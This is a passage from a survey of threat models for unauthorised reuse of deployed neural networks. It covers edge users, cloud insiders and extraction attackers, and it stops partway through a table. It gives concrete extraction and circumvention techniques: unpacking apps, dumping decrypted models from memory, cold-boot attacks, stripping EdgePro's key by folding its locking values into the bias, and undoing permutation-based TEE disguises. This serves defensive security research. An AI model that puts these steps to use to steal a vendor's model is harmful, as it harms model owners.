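# Threat models for unauthorised reuse of deployed neural networks: edge users, malicious cloud administrators and extraction attackers

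## What unauthorised reuse is and what a threat model states

Unauthorised reuse of a neural network means using a trained model against the terms on which its owner released it. The model consists of an architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers, and weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts and that the network's behaviour depends on. Training can take large amounts of data, expert labour and computer time, but the finished weights are stored in a file that anyone with read access can copy. Deploying a model therefore exposes something expensive to the buyers of a device, the staff of a data centre or the customers who send it questions.

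Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with an example in *Non-transferable Pruning*. Alice, a model vendor, builds a face recognition network and sells it inside a smart camera. Bob buys a camera and obtains the whole model, because it runs on the device. He then gathers data for a different task and trains the network further on it, turning it into a tool for making deepfakes, which are synthetic images or videos of real people.

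Bob uses fine-tuning, which means training an existing model's weights further on new data. A classifier has the form f(x) = Ω(Φ(x)), where the feature extractor Φ turns an image x into a list of numbers that describe it, and the output layer Ω, or "head", turns that list into an answer. Fine-tuning is useful to Bob because most of the training effort goes into Φ, and much of what Φ learns is useful for tasks other than Alice's. In full fine-tuning, Bob lets the weights of both parts change. In probing, he keeps Φ fixed and trains only a new Ω, which takes less data and less computing. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that probing requires only the lists of numbers that Φ returns, which companies such as OpenAI and Clarifai sell through online services, so Bob could probe a network whose weights he had never seen.

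The source domain is the data and task for which Alice built her model, and the target domain is the data and task Bob has in mind. How much he gains from her weights depends on how close the two domains are. When Ding and colleagues used digits on photographic backgrounds as the target, a network trained on synthetic digits gave a large head start with only a few examples, while a network trained on photographs of objects gave no apparent advantage. The deepfake story is therefore a rather loose fit. A face recogniser outputs identities and a deepfake needs something that generates images, so Bob would have to build a good deal around Alice's network. The paper's experiments only move models between image-classification datasets.

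### Running, repurposing and imitating

Bob's offence is one of three that are easily confused. The simplest is using a model without permission for the job its owner built it to do. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the commercial motive. AI firms install private models on customers' premises for licence fees of, say, a million dollars a year, and an insider who copies the model saves the customer the fee.

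Repurposing means using a model's weights for a task that the owner forbids, usually by fine-tuning or probing. This is Bob's only violation, because he paid for the camera and may use it to recognise faces as often as he likes.

Imitating means building a new model that reproduces some or all of the original's function. The usual method is distillation, which trains the new model on the original's outputs, so the imitator never needs the original's weights.

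A single project can do more than one of these things. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe how Stanford researchers made a compact chatbot called Alpaca by training the published weights of Meta's Llama model on answers from OpenAI's service. The project fine-tuned Llama and imitated OpenAI's model, so its label depends on which of the two one treats as the victim, the model under attack.

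### Where permission is unclear

"Unauthorised" is the harder half of the definition, and it has to mean "against the owner's stated terms", which is weaker than "unlawful". Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six researchers, some of them from institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned Llama 2 13B into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's terms prohibit military use, and a Meta policy director called any use by the army "unauthorized", but the company had few ways to enforce its terms. Anyone may download the weights, so this repurposing involved no break-in and only the licence makes it unauthorised. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such licences have much legal basis, because weights are probably not copyrightable and a traditional licence depends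 on copyright in the thing it licenses.

Meta's Joelle Pineau also played down the episode, calling ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) on which large models train. That comparison seems a poor measure of the risk, because Llama had already been trained on the large body of text, and fine-tuning is attractive because the second user does not have to supply it again. Still, Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do.

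The same technical steps can be legitimate. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched a model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese firm Moonshot AI publishes. A developer found Kimi's name in intercepted network traffic. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Moonshot then confirmed that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with a hosting company, which left only a question about attribution. An investigator with all of Composer 2's weights might have shown that it was derived from Kimi, but would still not have known whether anyone had done wrong.

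*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 "shadow APIs", found in 187 research papers. An API is the interface through which programs send queries to a model. These services use their own credentials to sell access to models such as GPT-5, in breach of the official terms. The model stays on the provider's server and the reseller learns nothing of its weights, so the reseller counts as running the model without permission, on behalf of customers the provider has not accepted.

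A reseller may also not be using the advertised model at all. The team queried 24 of these endpoints to identify the model behind each one, and 11 failed the check. On MedQA, a test of medical questions, endpoints sold as Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 37 per cent, against 83.82 per cent for Google's own service. A failed check is only probabilistic evidence of a swap, but a reseller that does substitute another model is cheating the customer. Resale can also help imitators. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes AI laboratories that buy access through such proxies to distil the company's models.

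Another case is a customer who trains a small model on purchased answers. The provider permits and charges for every query, but its terms forbid some or all of the training afterwards, depending on their wording. In the versions that Henderson and Lemley collected, OpenAI barred the use of output to develop models that "compete with OpenAI", while Microsoft barred its use to train "any other AI service". A shop that trains a small model to sort its own email would probably comply with OpenAI's terms but might well breach Microsoft's. Meta had such a clause for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3.1. Terms also bind only the people who agreed to them. If the customer posts the answers online, a stranger who never agreed to the terms can train on them and imitate the model just as well.

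### Three classes of protection

Ownership verification gathers evidence after the fact that a suspect model derives from the owner's, for instance from a watermark hidden in the model's weights or behaviour. Usage authorisation makes a model work only for someone who has a key or an approved device. Applicability authorisation, a term introduced in *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), makes a model useful only for permitted tasks, whoever holds it.

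Usage authorisation is meant to stop people from running a model without permission. *Deep-Lock* (2020) argues that a watermark can establish who owns a model but cannot prevent illegal use, so the owner should lock the network with a key and let it malfunction without one. Wang and colleagues object that anyone who has the key can apply the model to any data. This objection applies to Bob, who would not have bought a camera that could not run the model, and so in effect already holds a key.

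Applicability authorisation aims to prevent a model from being repurposed. Wang and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants it to fail on teenagers. The owner may degrade the model on a named forbidden domain, or may treat everything outside the source domain as forbidden. The second option is much broader, and many owners would not want it. *Probe-Me-Not* adds a middle category of "admissible" domains, where the owner permits use without vouching for the results. Applicability authorisation does not stop a rival from copying Alice's model to recognise faces, because she kept the model working for that task.

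Imitation fits neither class well, because the imitator is often a paying customer who has the key and queries the model only on the permitted task. The remaining option, ownership verification, can in principle address all three kinds of reuse, but it helps against an imitator only if the evidence survives in a model with entirely new weights. Even then, the owner must show that the use lacked permission.

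Authors draw these boundaries differently. *Say No to Freeloader* (2024) places the question "Who can use the model" under ownership verification, whereas Wang and colleagues would call it usage authorisation. *CHIP* (2025) combines two classes. A signature inside the network lets the owner prove ownership, and each registered user needs a personal "passport" to use the model normally. A method's label is therefore a poor guide to what it stops, so one has to look at its threat model.

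### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and can do, and what the defender can do. Without one, the claim that a protection works has no definite meaning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For reuse, it helps to separate five parts: the attacker's goal, position, knowledge and resources, and the defender's powers. Position means how the attacker reaches the model, whether through physical access to the device, from inside the data centre or through a query interface.

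The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box access, in which the attacker sees the weights and internal values, and black-box access, in which the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. NIST reserves "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the training data, and uses an intermediate class, "gray-box", for one who has the weights but not the data. Most papers on reuse would call Bob a white-box attacker, but he is a gray-box attacker under NIST's definition.

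An attacker's resources are data and computing power. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), a survey of applicability authorisation, groups attackers by the data they hold, because an attacker with a little source-domain data and one with labelled target-domain data have different ways of undoing a protection.

*Non-transferable Pruning* and *Probe-Me-Not* come from overlapping teams at Northeastern University in Boston, and they fill in the five parts quite differently.

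| Part | *Non-transferable Pruning* | *Probe-Me-Not* |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A new model for a malicious task, built efficiently from the victim's learned knowledge | Accurate classification of data from a prohibited domain |
| Position | User of an edge device, malicious cloud administrator, or outsider capable of extraction | User of a feature extractor, as an online service or a private local model |
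| Knowledge | Complete architecture and weights | The extractor's outputs only |
| Resources | A subset of the target data and "sufficient" computing | A small share of the target data, such as 10 per cent, and freedom to train any head |
| Defender's powers | Changes the model before release, using samples from the target domain | Changes the extractor before release, with labelled samples, unlabelled samples or only a description of the forbidden domain |

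The profile in the first column does not specify the size of the subset or how much computing is sufficient. It defines the defender's success more exactly. The model must keep its performance on the source domain, and on the target domain the fine-tuned version must do no better than a network trained from scratch on the same data. This from-scratch baseline is a sensible yardstick, since nothing Alice does to her weights can stop Bob from training his own network. Ding and colleagues try to hold him to that level by pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. They assume that Alice knows in advance which task to forbid and has data from it.

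The profile's central claim is that it fits all three attackers. It gives the camera's buyer, the cloud administrator and the extraction attacker the full weights, some target data and enough computing power, even though they are very different people. A reasonable argument for this is that a protection that holds against someone who has everything ought to hold against someone who has less. NIST defends the study of white-box attacks as a test against worst-case adversaries.

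The argument is weakest for the extraction attacker. To support the claim that attackers can easily extract models from devices, Ding and colleagues cite three attacks that read signals from hardware, including *Hermes Attack*. In that paper, the attacker is in Bob's position, as a customer with physical access to the machine, and taps the link between the main processor and the graphics card. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt complete models this way in 5 to 17 minutes, with exactly the original accuracy on 10,000 test images.

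An outsider who can only send queries is in a weaker position. NIST cites research as showing that exact extraction is impossible and that such an attacker can at best obtain a different model that performs about as well. The impossibility claim is a strong one, since NIST also lists methods that compute weights algebraically. The attacker therefore usually gets a surrogate, a working imitation with its own weights. If Alice's protection consists of particular changes to her weights, the surrogate may not contain them. Worst-case reasoning does not cover this attacker, who holds a different model from Bob's and may not have to deal with the protection.

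The reasoning is sound for Bob, but it assumes that nothing on the camera prevents him from accessing the weights.

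## The edge user who holds the device

An edge user is someone who holds the phone, camera or other device on which a model runs. Papers on model protection often use the term more broadly. *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) assumes an adversary who can read the device's memory at any time. This adversary may be the actual user, malicious third-party software or an infected operating system. A company that resells the model and a thief with laboratory tools also fit the description, but they can access quite different parts of the device.

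The owner is the best-placed attacker because he can unpack the app, copy its files and spend as long as he likes on them. If he jailbreaks the phone, removing the manufacturer's restrictions to gain full administrative control, he can also read the memory of running programs. *TZ-LLM* (2025) gives jailbreaking as the reason language models on phones need protection.

A reseller may not need to read the weights. Vendors such as the Chinese firm SenseTime sell face recognition to app developers as a software package with an encrypted model inside, plus a licence file that the software checks before it decrypts the model. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) found in *Mind Your Weight(s)* that developers usually ship the licence file unprotected in their apps, where another company can copy it. They counted 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one licence shared by 12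 companies. This suggests illegal use but doesn't prove it, because related firms might have bought a licence together. Companies have a clear motive to copy licences, since the vendor Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for one that worked offline, and a vendor cannot count the devices that use an offline licence.

Malicious software on someone else's phone normally has less access than the phone's owner, because phone operating systems keep apps out of each other's memory. The malware's author also has little reason to steal a model that they could get by installing the same app. This attack is more plausible where a firm installs a private model on a few of its own machines.

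A thief who has the device but not its password has to attack the hardware, for instance by measuring its power use or reading its memory chips.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI on mobile devices, sort attackers by what they can access. A model-level attacker obtains the stored model, while an execution-level attacker observes the device as it loads and runs the model. Huang and colleagues consider model-level attacks practical because vendors ship the model file to every customer. They consider execution-level attacks practical on the attacker's own phone, but think such attacks require a much stronger assumption on another person's phone. Bob owns his camera, so he can try both kinds of attack.

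### Where the model is readable

The free program Apktool unpacks an Android app's package into something close to its original files. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) reports that most models are in one of two folders, "assets" or "res/raw", often with a suffix that identifies them, such as ".tflite". Searching these files without running the app is called static analysis.

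Users can extract models from large companies' products. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) took apart the Android service that detects nudity in images and blurs them. On a Pixel 6 phone, they searched the files the service had downloaded and found the classifier by the letters "TFL3" near the start of the file, which mark Google's TensorFlow Lite format. All three work at Skyld, a firm that protects models, so they have an interest in showing that such theft is easy. But they describe the steps in enough detail for others to repeat them.

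As SafetyCore shows, a model may reach the device after the app does. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no model, and so had to download one. Downloading the model separately keeps it out of the app package but may only move it to another folder on the device.

That happened with Gemini Nano, Google's small language model. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reported that Chrome downloads the model to desktop computers by default, as a multi-gigabyte file called weights.bin. People had already copied the model from earlier versions of the browser. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, names the Windows folder that holds the file and explains how to run it with MediaPipe, Google's public toolkit. Another user, wave-on-discord,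 posted a copy that also loads in MediaPipe, described in *gemini nano extracted from chrome*. The repository, *gemini-nano*, lists a weights file of 1.78 GB. These were model-level attacks in Huang and colleagues' terms, and about the simplest possible.

Some developers encrypt the stored file. The app must then decrypt it in memory, because the inference engine, the software library that runs the network, can only parse certain formats. An attacker can run the app and watch for this moment, a technique called dynamic analysis. Frida, a tool that inserts code into a running program, lets a user with administrative control intercept the call that loads the model and save the data passing through it. Most inference engines are open source, so the right call is fairly easy to find.

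Sun and colleagues built an automatic version, ModelXtractor. By default, it copies a block of memory just before the app releases it. This worked for 12 of the 15 extracted models they list, because the apps had not erased the decrypted model when they finished with it.

The weights are finally sent to the accelerator, a graphics processor or specialised chip that does the heavy arithmetic. More than half of the machine-learning apps in Sun and colleagues' sample used a graphics processor. *Hermes Attack* recovered complete models from the traffic to the accelerator on a desktop machine.

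Side channels are physical traces of a computation, such as its power consumption, timing or electromagnetic emissions. *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel* reports success rates of up to 96.7 per cent on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for AI applications, and up to 87.5 per cent under harder conditions. Huang and colleagues describe such power attacks as ways to infer the architecture. An attacker who learns only the arrangement of the layers still has to train the weights, whereas the attacker in *Non-transferable Pruning* starts with all of them.

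### Freezing the memory

A thief can also get the weights, sometimes cheaply. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) attacked a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive single-board computer, that was sending a model to Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. They assumed the owner had set a password, encrypted the memory card and turned on Intel's model encryption.

Their method is a cold-boot attack. Memory chips lose their contents when the power goes off, but much more slowly when very cold. The attacker sprays the Pi's memory with an air duster while the model is running, swaps the memory card for one of his own and restarts the machine. His card contains a program that copies the old contents of memory before anything overwrites them. Afterwards he can put the original card back, and the device works as before.

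At −30 °C the team recovered about 99.96 per cent of the data. This fell to 99 per cent at −20 °C and 62 per cent at −10 °C, so an attacker has to work quickly. Repeating the attack did not help, because the errors tended to hit the same bits each time. The architecture description is a structured text file, which the team could repair completely. The weights kept an error rate of 0.04 per cent, and the recovered models lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy. At the higher error rates reported in earlier cold-boot studies, the accuracy loss reached 70 per cent, but the team cut it to under 10 per cent by distillation, without the original training data.

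Won and colleagues put the cost of equipment below $10, compared with $1,000 to $10,000 for an earlier power attack and over $100,000 for one that injected faults into the chip. Their attack relies on the Raspberry Pi leaving old memory contents in place when it starts up, so the price does not apply to every device. Intel responded by recommending secure hardware enclaves, which a cheap host computer may not have.

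### How many apps leave their models exposed

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran models on the device, and 602 of these, or 41 per cent, stored them unencrypted. Only 26 per cent of the machine-learning apps on Google Play encrypted their models, against 66 per cent on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

The same study is the source of the often-cited figure that attackers can also extract 66 per cent of protected models, repeated for example in *NeuroDeX* (2025). The team analysed 82 apps with encrypted models, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 of them, which the attack requires, and extracted models from 18. That is 62 per cent of the apps where the feature ran and 22 per cent of those analysed. Neither percentage describes protected apps in general, because the researchers deliberately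 chose many of the 82 for the popularity of their models.

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) give a larger and newer count in *SoK*, another survey of the same type. In about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards, they found 16,500 models, 3,000 of them distinct. They could read 48.81 per cent of all the models, and 33.83 per cent of the distinct ones, straight from the packages. They also report that the readable share rose over the period, despite greater awareness and more available defences.

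It is hard to say whether protection has improved or worsened since the first study, because Sun and colleagues' headline figure counts apps and Nayan and colleagues count models. The two newer percentages differ because models that appear in many apps are more often unencrypted. Some of these are probably free public models that nobody had a reason to hide, so the share of valuable private models that are unencrypted may be lower than either percentage.

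Extraction from memory went much worse in the newer study, where Nayan and colleagues tried ModelXtractor on ten encrypted models and recovered nothing useful. Some apps resisted instrumentation, others never ran the model, and several required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account. *THEMIS* (2025) reports that developers' custom decryption routines also hinder extraction, because a tool that looks for the usual routines copies an empty block of memory.

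These failures are better evidence about mass theft than about Bob. A researcher who wants to test hundreds of banking apps cannot open an account at each bank, but a real customer already has an account and needs only one model. One successful extraction can also expose a model that many apps share. The 18 models that Sun and colleagues extracted were in use in 347 apps.

### Encryption and obfuscation

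File encryption adds little delay. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 in 0.02 seconds. Encryption stops anyone who only unpacks apps, and so it prevents theft on a large scale. It does little against an owner who inspects memory, and adding more layers does not seem to help. One loan app in Sun and colleagues' study encrypted each of its models and then the bundle containing them, but ModelXtractor still found decrypted models in memory.

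Obfuscation makes a model hard to understand without stopping it from running. A developer can rename the layers, add useless ones, or turn the whole network into program code so that there is no model file to find. Huang and colleagues report that one such tool, DynaMO, cut the share of extractable weights from 98.76 to 52.52 per cent but used 28.1 per cent more memory. Attackers can also reverse the conversion into code, since *NeuroDeX* and several earlier tools decompile such programs back into models.

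Huang and colleagues explain why obfuscation can offer only limited protection. The disguised network must still compute the original function, so the app has to combine the network's hidden pieces whenever it uses it, and an attacker can watch this happen.

### Locks that need a key

Usage authorisation goes further because, in principle, the model is useless without the key, even to a thief who copies every weight.

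Chen and colleagues' method, EdgePro, puts the key inside the network's calculations. A layer consists of units called neurons, each of which passes a number, its activation, to the next layer. The owner picks some neurons at random, typically 5 per cent in each layer, as "authorisation neurons". When a legitimate device runs the model, it discards the activations of these neurons and uses secret constants instead, the "locking values". It also multiplies each layer's output by a secret scale factor. With the key in place, a neuron in the next layer computes

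a = γ · ReLU(Σ wx + b + V)

Here Σ wx is the sum, over the ordinary neurons, of each activation x times its weight w. The term b is a learned bias, V is the sum of the locking values, γ is the scale factor, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The owner then trains the network to depend on the key. She splits the training data in half, applying the key and training towards the correct labels on one half, and leaving the key out and training towards random wrong labels on the other. She alternates between the two kinds of batch until the network is accurate with the key. She then only has to encrypt and store the list of neurons, the locking values and the scale factors, which is far less data than the full set of weights.

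Chen and colleagues tested this on standard image datasets. The figures below are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | EdgePro with key | EdgePro without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 100.00 | 99.29 | 10.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.28 | 87.10 | 11.71 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 73.77 | 70.52 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 55.47 | 55.10 | 0.35 |

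Without the key, all four networks do about as badly as random guessing. Authorised users mostly lose little accuracy, but the slowdown varies more between networks. The time to process 1,000 images rose from 0.76 to 0.90 seconds with ResNet-18 and from 0.86 to 1.83 seconds with VGG-19.

The team also tested its own lock. In one test, the attacker guesses the key by changing neurons one at a time and watching the output. When a small digit-recognition network had a single authorisation neuron, an attacker who knew the scale factors and the right layer restored 97.90 per cent accuracy in 16 seconds. The attacker changed the wrong neuron to the wrong value, but the effect was similar enough to that of the correct key. With two authorisation neurons, the same search took over 13 hours, and an attacker who did not know the layers ran out of time. Chen and colleagues recommend locking 10 per cent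 of the neurons.

Removing neurons was less effective. It worked best on the digit network, where deleting 60 per cent of the neurons raised accuracy without the key from 11.10 to 62.33 per cent. The paper counts this as a failed attack, which seems to overstate the lock's protection. On the harder datasets accuracy stayed low. Fine-tuning did not restore the networks for these datasets to a usable level either, but the attacker had only a tenth of the test images, about ten per class for CIFAR-100, and Bob might well have more.

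All these tests assume that the attacker has a locked model but not the key. The paper's threat model assumes a much stronger attacker, with full access to the memory of a device authorised to run the model. That device has to decrypt the key and write the locking values into the network every time it classifies an image. The attacker could read those values from memory with the same kind of tool that Sun and colleagues used, but Chen and colleagues do not test this.

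Bob would only have to do this once, because the locking values are the same for every image and V is therefore a constant. He can add V to the bias b, delete the connections from the authorisation neurons, and then multiply the next layer's weights by γ. The result is an ordinary network that gives the same answers without a key.

MMGuard, another lock that Huang and colleagues describe, ties the model to a particular app by deriving the key from the app's signature. A model copied into a different app stops working properly, which would hinder a reseller. MMGuard also makes the app refuse an altered model. The automatic version worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up. But the customer can still inspect or change the code that generates the key and unpacks the weights, because it runs on his phone.

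### Does running a model mean giving it away?

Most of these attacks rest on a simple argument. A device that answers queries by itself must contain everything needed to compute the answers, so at some point it must hold the weights in usable form. The person who controls the device can read whatever it holds, and can therefore take the model, whatever the vendor did to the file beforehand. According to Nayan and colleagues, attackers who read memory work from a version of this argument. They assume that the device will eventually load plaintext copies of the weights, however many times the vendor encrypted them.

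A vendor can avoid this threat by keeping the model on a server, and Sun and colleagues found almost as many apps doing that as running models locally. But the app then needs a network connection and has to send the user's data to the server, both of which local models are meant to avoid.

The weights may not have to appear in usable form. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with the weights while they stay encrypted, but Nayan and colleagues judge it far too slow for real applications. Faster schemes give the graphics processor disguised weights and undo the disguise in protected hardware, but Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) broke several of them in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*.

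Someone who controls a device cannot always read everything on it. An ordinary user without administrative rights cannot see another program's memory, and some processors have a region designed so that even the operating system cannot read it. On hardware without such a region, a determined owner can read the model, and *DeepFreeze* shows that a thief who never learns the password may be able to as well.

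An attacker also needs a usable copy. Device models are usually in formats that can only run a network, whereas fine-tuning needs gradients, which a training program uses to adjust each weight. Vendors also often quantise the weights, rounding them to small integers to save space. Guyomard and colleagues overcame both obstacles with an existing conversion tool. The file contains the scale s and offset z that the vendor used for rounding, so an attacker can estimate each original weight as s(q − z), where q is the stored integer. For SafetyCore, they saw no significant difference between the rebuilt model and the original. They used the rebuilt model to design images that fool the detector, but it also supplies the gradients Bob needs for fine-tuning.

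The edge user must also work out what the inputs and outputs mean, though this is rarely a serious barrier. The person who posted Gemini Nano first thought it was a base model, which is not trained to follow instructions, but later changed their mind. Sun and colleagues judged that over 81 per cent of the apps they studied contained models that an attacker could use directly. A later tool, DeMistify, also reuses the app's own code around the model, and according to *NeuroDeX* it successfully ran 82.73 per cent of the models.

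Full access to the weights is therefore a fair assumption for the owner of an ordinary phone or camera. It overstates the access of malicious software without administrative rights, and of a thief who has measured only the power supply. Bob's access would be doubtful if the camera ran the network in memory he could not read.

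## Hiding part of a model in secure hardware on the device

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor designed so that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter its code and memory. Many phones have one. Arm's version, TrustZone, divides the phone into a normal world, which runs the usual operating system and the user's apps, and a secure world, which runs its own small operating system. A hardware controller blocks the normal world from reading the secure world's memory. Intel's SGX does a similar job on some desktop processors.

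If Alice's camera ran her network in secure hardware, Bob would have black-box rather than white-box access, and stealing the model would be much harder. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, note that white-box theft usually takes a negligible number of queries, while black-box theft takes tens of thousands and yields a less accurate copy. They also checked 24 popular Android apps and found that all of them returned only the final label, without probabilities, which gives a black-box attacker even less information.

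Running a neural network inside a TEE is slow, because a TEE on an ordinary device usually runs on the main processor and cannot use the much faster graphics processor (GPU). Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work reporting slowdowns of up to 50 times. In their own test on a desktop computer, the image classifier VGG16 processed 1.55 images per second inside SGX and 103 on the GPU. They take 30 per second as the minimum for real-time use. Some recent server GPUs have TEEs, but the GPUs in most consumer devices do not.

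### Splitting the network

Most designers responded by keeping part of the network in the TEE and running the rest on the GPU, whose memory Bob can read. They assumed he could learn little more from the exposed part than from the network's outputs. Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published designs into five kinds and attacked one of each. The last column of the table gives the stolen copy's average accuracy as a multiple of what a black-box attacker achieved.

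| System | What stays in the TEE | Accuracy of the copy (black-box = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1 per cent of weights, and the non-linear layers | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random fifth of the layers; a secret number multiplies the rest | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | The non-linear layers; a disguise covers the rest | 4.28 |
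| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 3.76 to 3.92 for the protected models and 4.24 for no protection. In both sets, the attacker did nearly as well against the protected models as against an unprotected one.

The attack works because companies usually fine-tune a public pretrained model on private data instead of training from scratch. The attacker downloads the same public model, or an equivalent one, and replaces its weights with any that the GPU exposes, keeping the public weights for the hidden parts. He then queries the protected model with examples amounting to less than 1 per cent of its training set, and trains his copy on the answers. The black-box attacker does the same but never sees any of the private weights.

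With the ResNet18 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the black-box copy classified 15.41 per cent of test images correctly. The copy taken from DarkneTZ reached 70.11 per cent and the one from ShadowNet 78.51 per cent, compared with 81.63 per cent for the unprotected model. The team recovered 95 per cent of ShadowNet's disguised weights.

Individual results differed from the averages. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the black-box copy was already right 45 to 49 per cent of the time, so no attack could reach much more than double that accuracy. SOTER gave real protection in one case, cutting the accuracy of a stolen AlexNet from 76.55 to 37.60 per cent.

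An owner could put more of the network into the TEE, but it is hard to know how much is enough. Protecting AlexNet by hiding its deepest layers would mean moving all of the computation into the TEE for CIFAR-10, but only 39 per cent for STL10, another image set. The average share needed to reach black-box security ranged from 82 to 95 per cent of the computation across the four adjustable designs, which gives up most of the speed that splitting was meant to preserve. The owner would also have to attack her own model at each setting to find the right share.

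Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the owner fine-tuning the model before dividing it. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so both the part inside the secure hardware and the part outside it contain private information.

### Splitting before training

TEESlice divides the model before training it on private data. The owner takes a public model as a "backbone" and leaves its weights unchanged. She adds small private layers called slices, each of which takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a later one. She trains only the slices on her private data. Training also gives each slice an importance score. The owner repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the others, as long as accuracy stays within about 1 per cent of an ordinary fine-tuned model's. On the device, the TEE holds the slices and the backbone's non-linear layers. The GPU holds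 only the backbone's linear layers, which are already public.

Bob could still learn about the slices by watching the numbers that pass through the GPU. The TEE therefore adds a random mask r to each input h before sending it out. A linear layer g has the property that

g(h + r) = g(h) + g(r)

so the TEE can subtract g(r), which it or the vendor has worked out beforehand, and recover the true result. The calculation uses whole numbers modulo a large prime, which makes the masked input look random.

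TEESlice did about 5 per cent of the computation inside the TEE on average. On the desktop machine it processed 41 to 86 images per second, fast enough for real-time use. Stolen copies averaged 1.23 times the black-box accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues call black-box-level security. That seems a little generous, because on STL10 the stolen copies of all three networks beat the black-box accuracy, with VGG16 reaching 32.92 per cent against 18.97. But a copy of an unprotected VGG16 reached 90.03 per cent, so the improvement over the older designs is very large.

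The main drawback of TEESlice is that it cannot protect a finished model. The owner has to build the network for TEESlice from the start, on top of a public model that suits her task.

### Disguising all the weights

Other designers tried to protect finished models by giving the GPU every large layer in disguise. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, shuffle the weights. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If π is a matrix that reorders a list of numbers and πᵀ reverses it, then

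(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

The GPU holds the shuffled weights πᵀW, which give the right answer only if the input arrives in the matching order. The TEE keeps the permutation π secret and reorders the numbers as they pass from layer to layer. This took under 0.1 per cent of the model's computation in every case tested.

Li and colleagues argue that nobody could undo the shuffle, because the chance of guessing the order of d rows is 1/d!, and d is 4,096 in a model such as LLaMA. In their experiments, an attacker who copied the shuffled weights and trained from them reached 1.01 times the black-box accuracy.

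The figure of 1/d! is correct, but it only matters if the attacker has to guess. He can instead look for something that shuffling leaves unchanged, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2026 for a whole family of these disguises. They showed that the earlier schemes all release some version of

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where W is the private weight matrix of one layer and the other four letters are secrets held in the TEE:

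- S is a sparse matrix, almost all zeros, so adding it changes only a few weights.
- L is a low-rank matrix. It can change every weight, but all its columns are combinations of a few secret columns.
- D is a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each column of weights by its own number.
- Π is a permutation matrix, which puts the columns in a different order.

NNSplitter uses only S and alters about 0.002 per cent of the weights. LoRO uses only L. SOTER and the later TSQP use D. TransLinkGuard uses Π, though it shuffles rows instead of columns, which makes no difference to the argument. ArrowCloak combines three of the four by rescaling each column, adding a multiple of one secret column to it, and shuffling the result.

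A completely random mask would hide the weights much better, but nobody uses one because removing it would take too much computation. When the GPU returns XW̃ for a batch of inputs X, the TEE has to restore the order, divide out the scaling, and subtract XS and XL. These steps are fast only because the secret matrices are so structured. Removing a dense random mask R would mean computing XR, which takes as long as computing XW.

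### Why the disguise leaks

A column of weights is a vector with a length and a direction. Scaling changes its length and shuffling changes its position in the matrix, but neither changes its direction.

For example, suppose a private layer has rows (3, 2) and (4, 1), so its columns are (3, 4) and (2, 1). If D multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, they become (6, 8) and (10, 5). Π then swaps them, so the GPU holds a matrix with rows (10, 6) and (5, 8). This matrix looks very different from the original, but each column keeps its direction, since (10, 5) is a multiple of (2, 1) and (6, 8) is a multiple of (3, 4).

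Suppose the owner made this layer by fine-tuning a public one with columns (3, 5) and (3, 1). The attacker can compare the directions of columns using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Released column | Similarity to public column (3, 5) | Similarity to public column (3, 1) |
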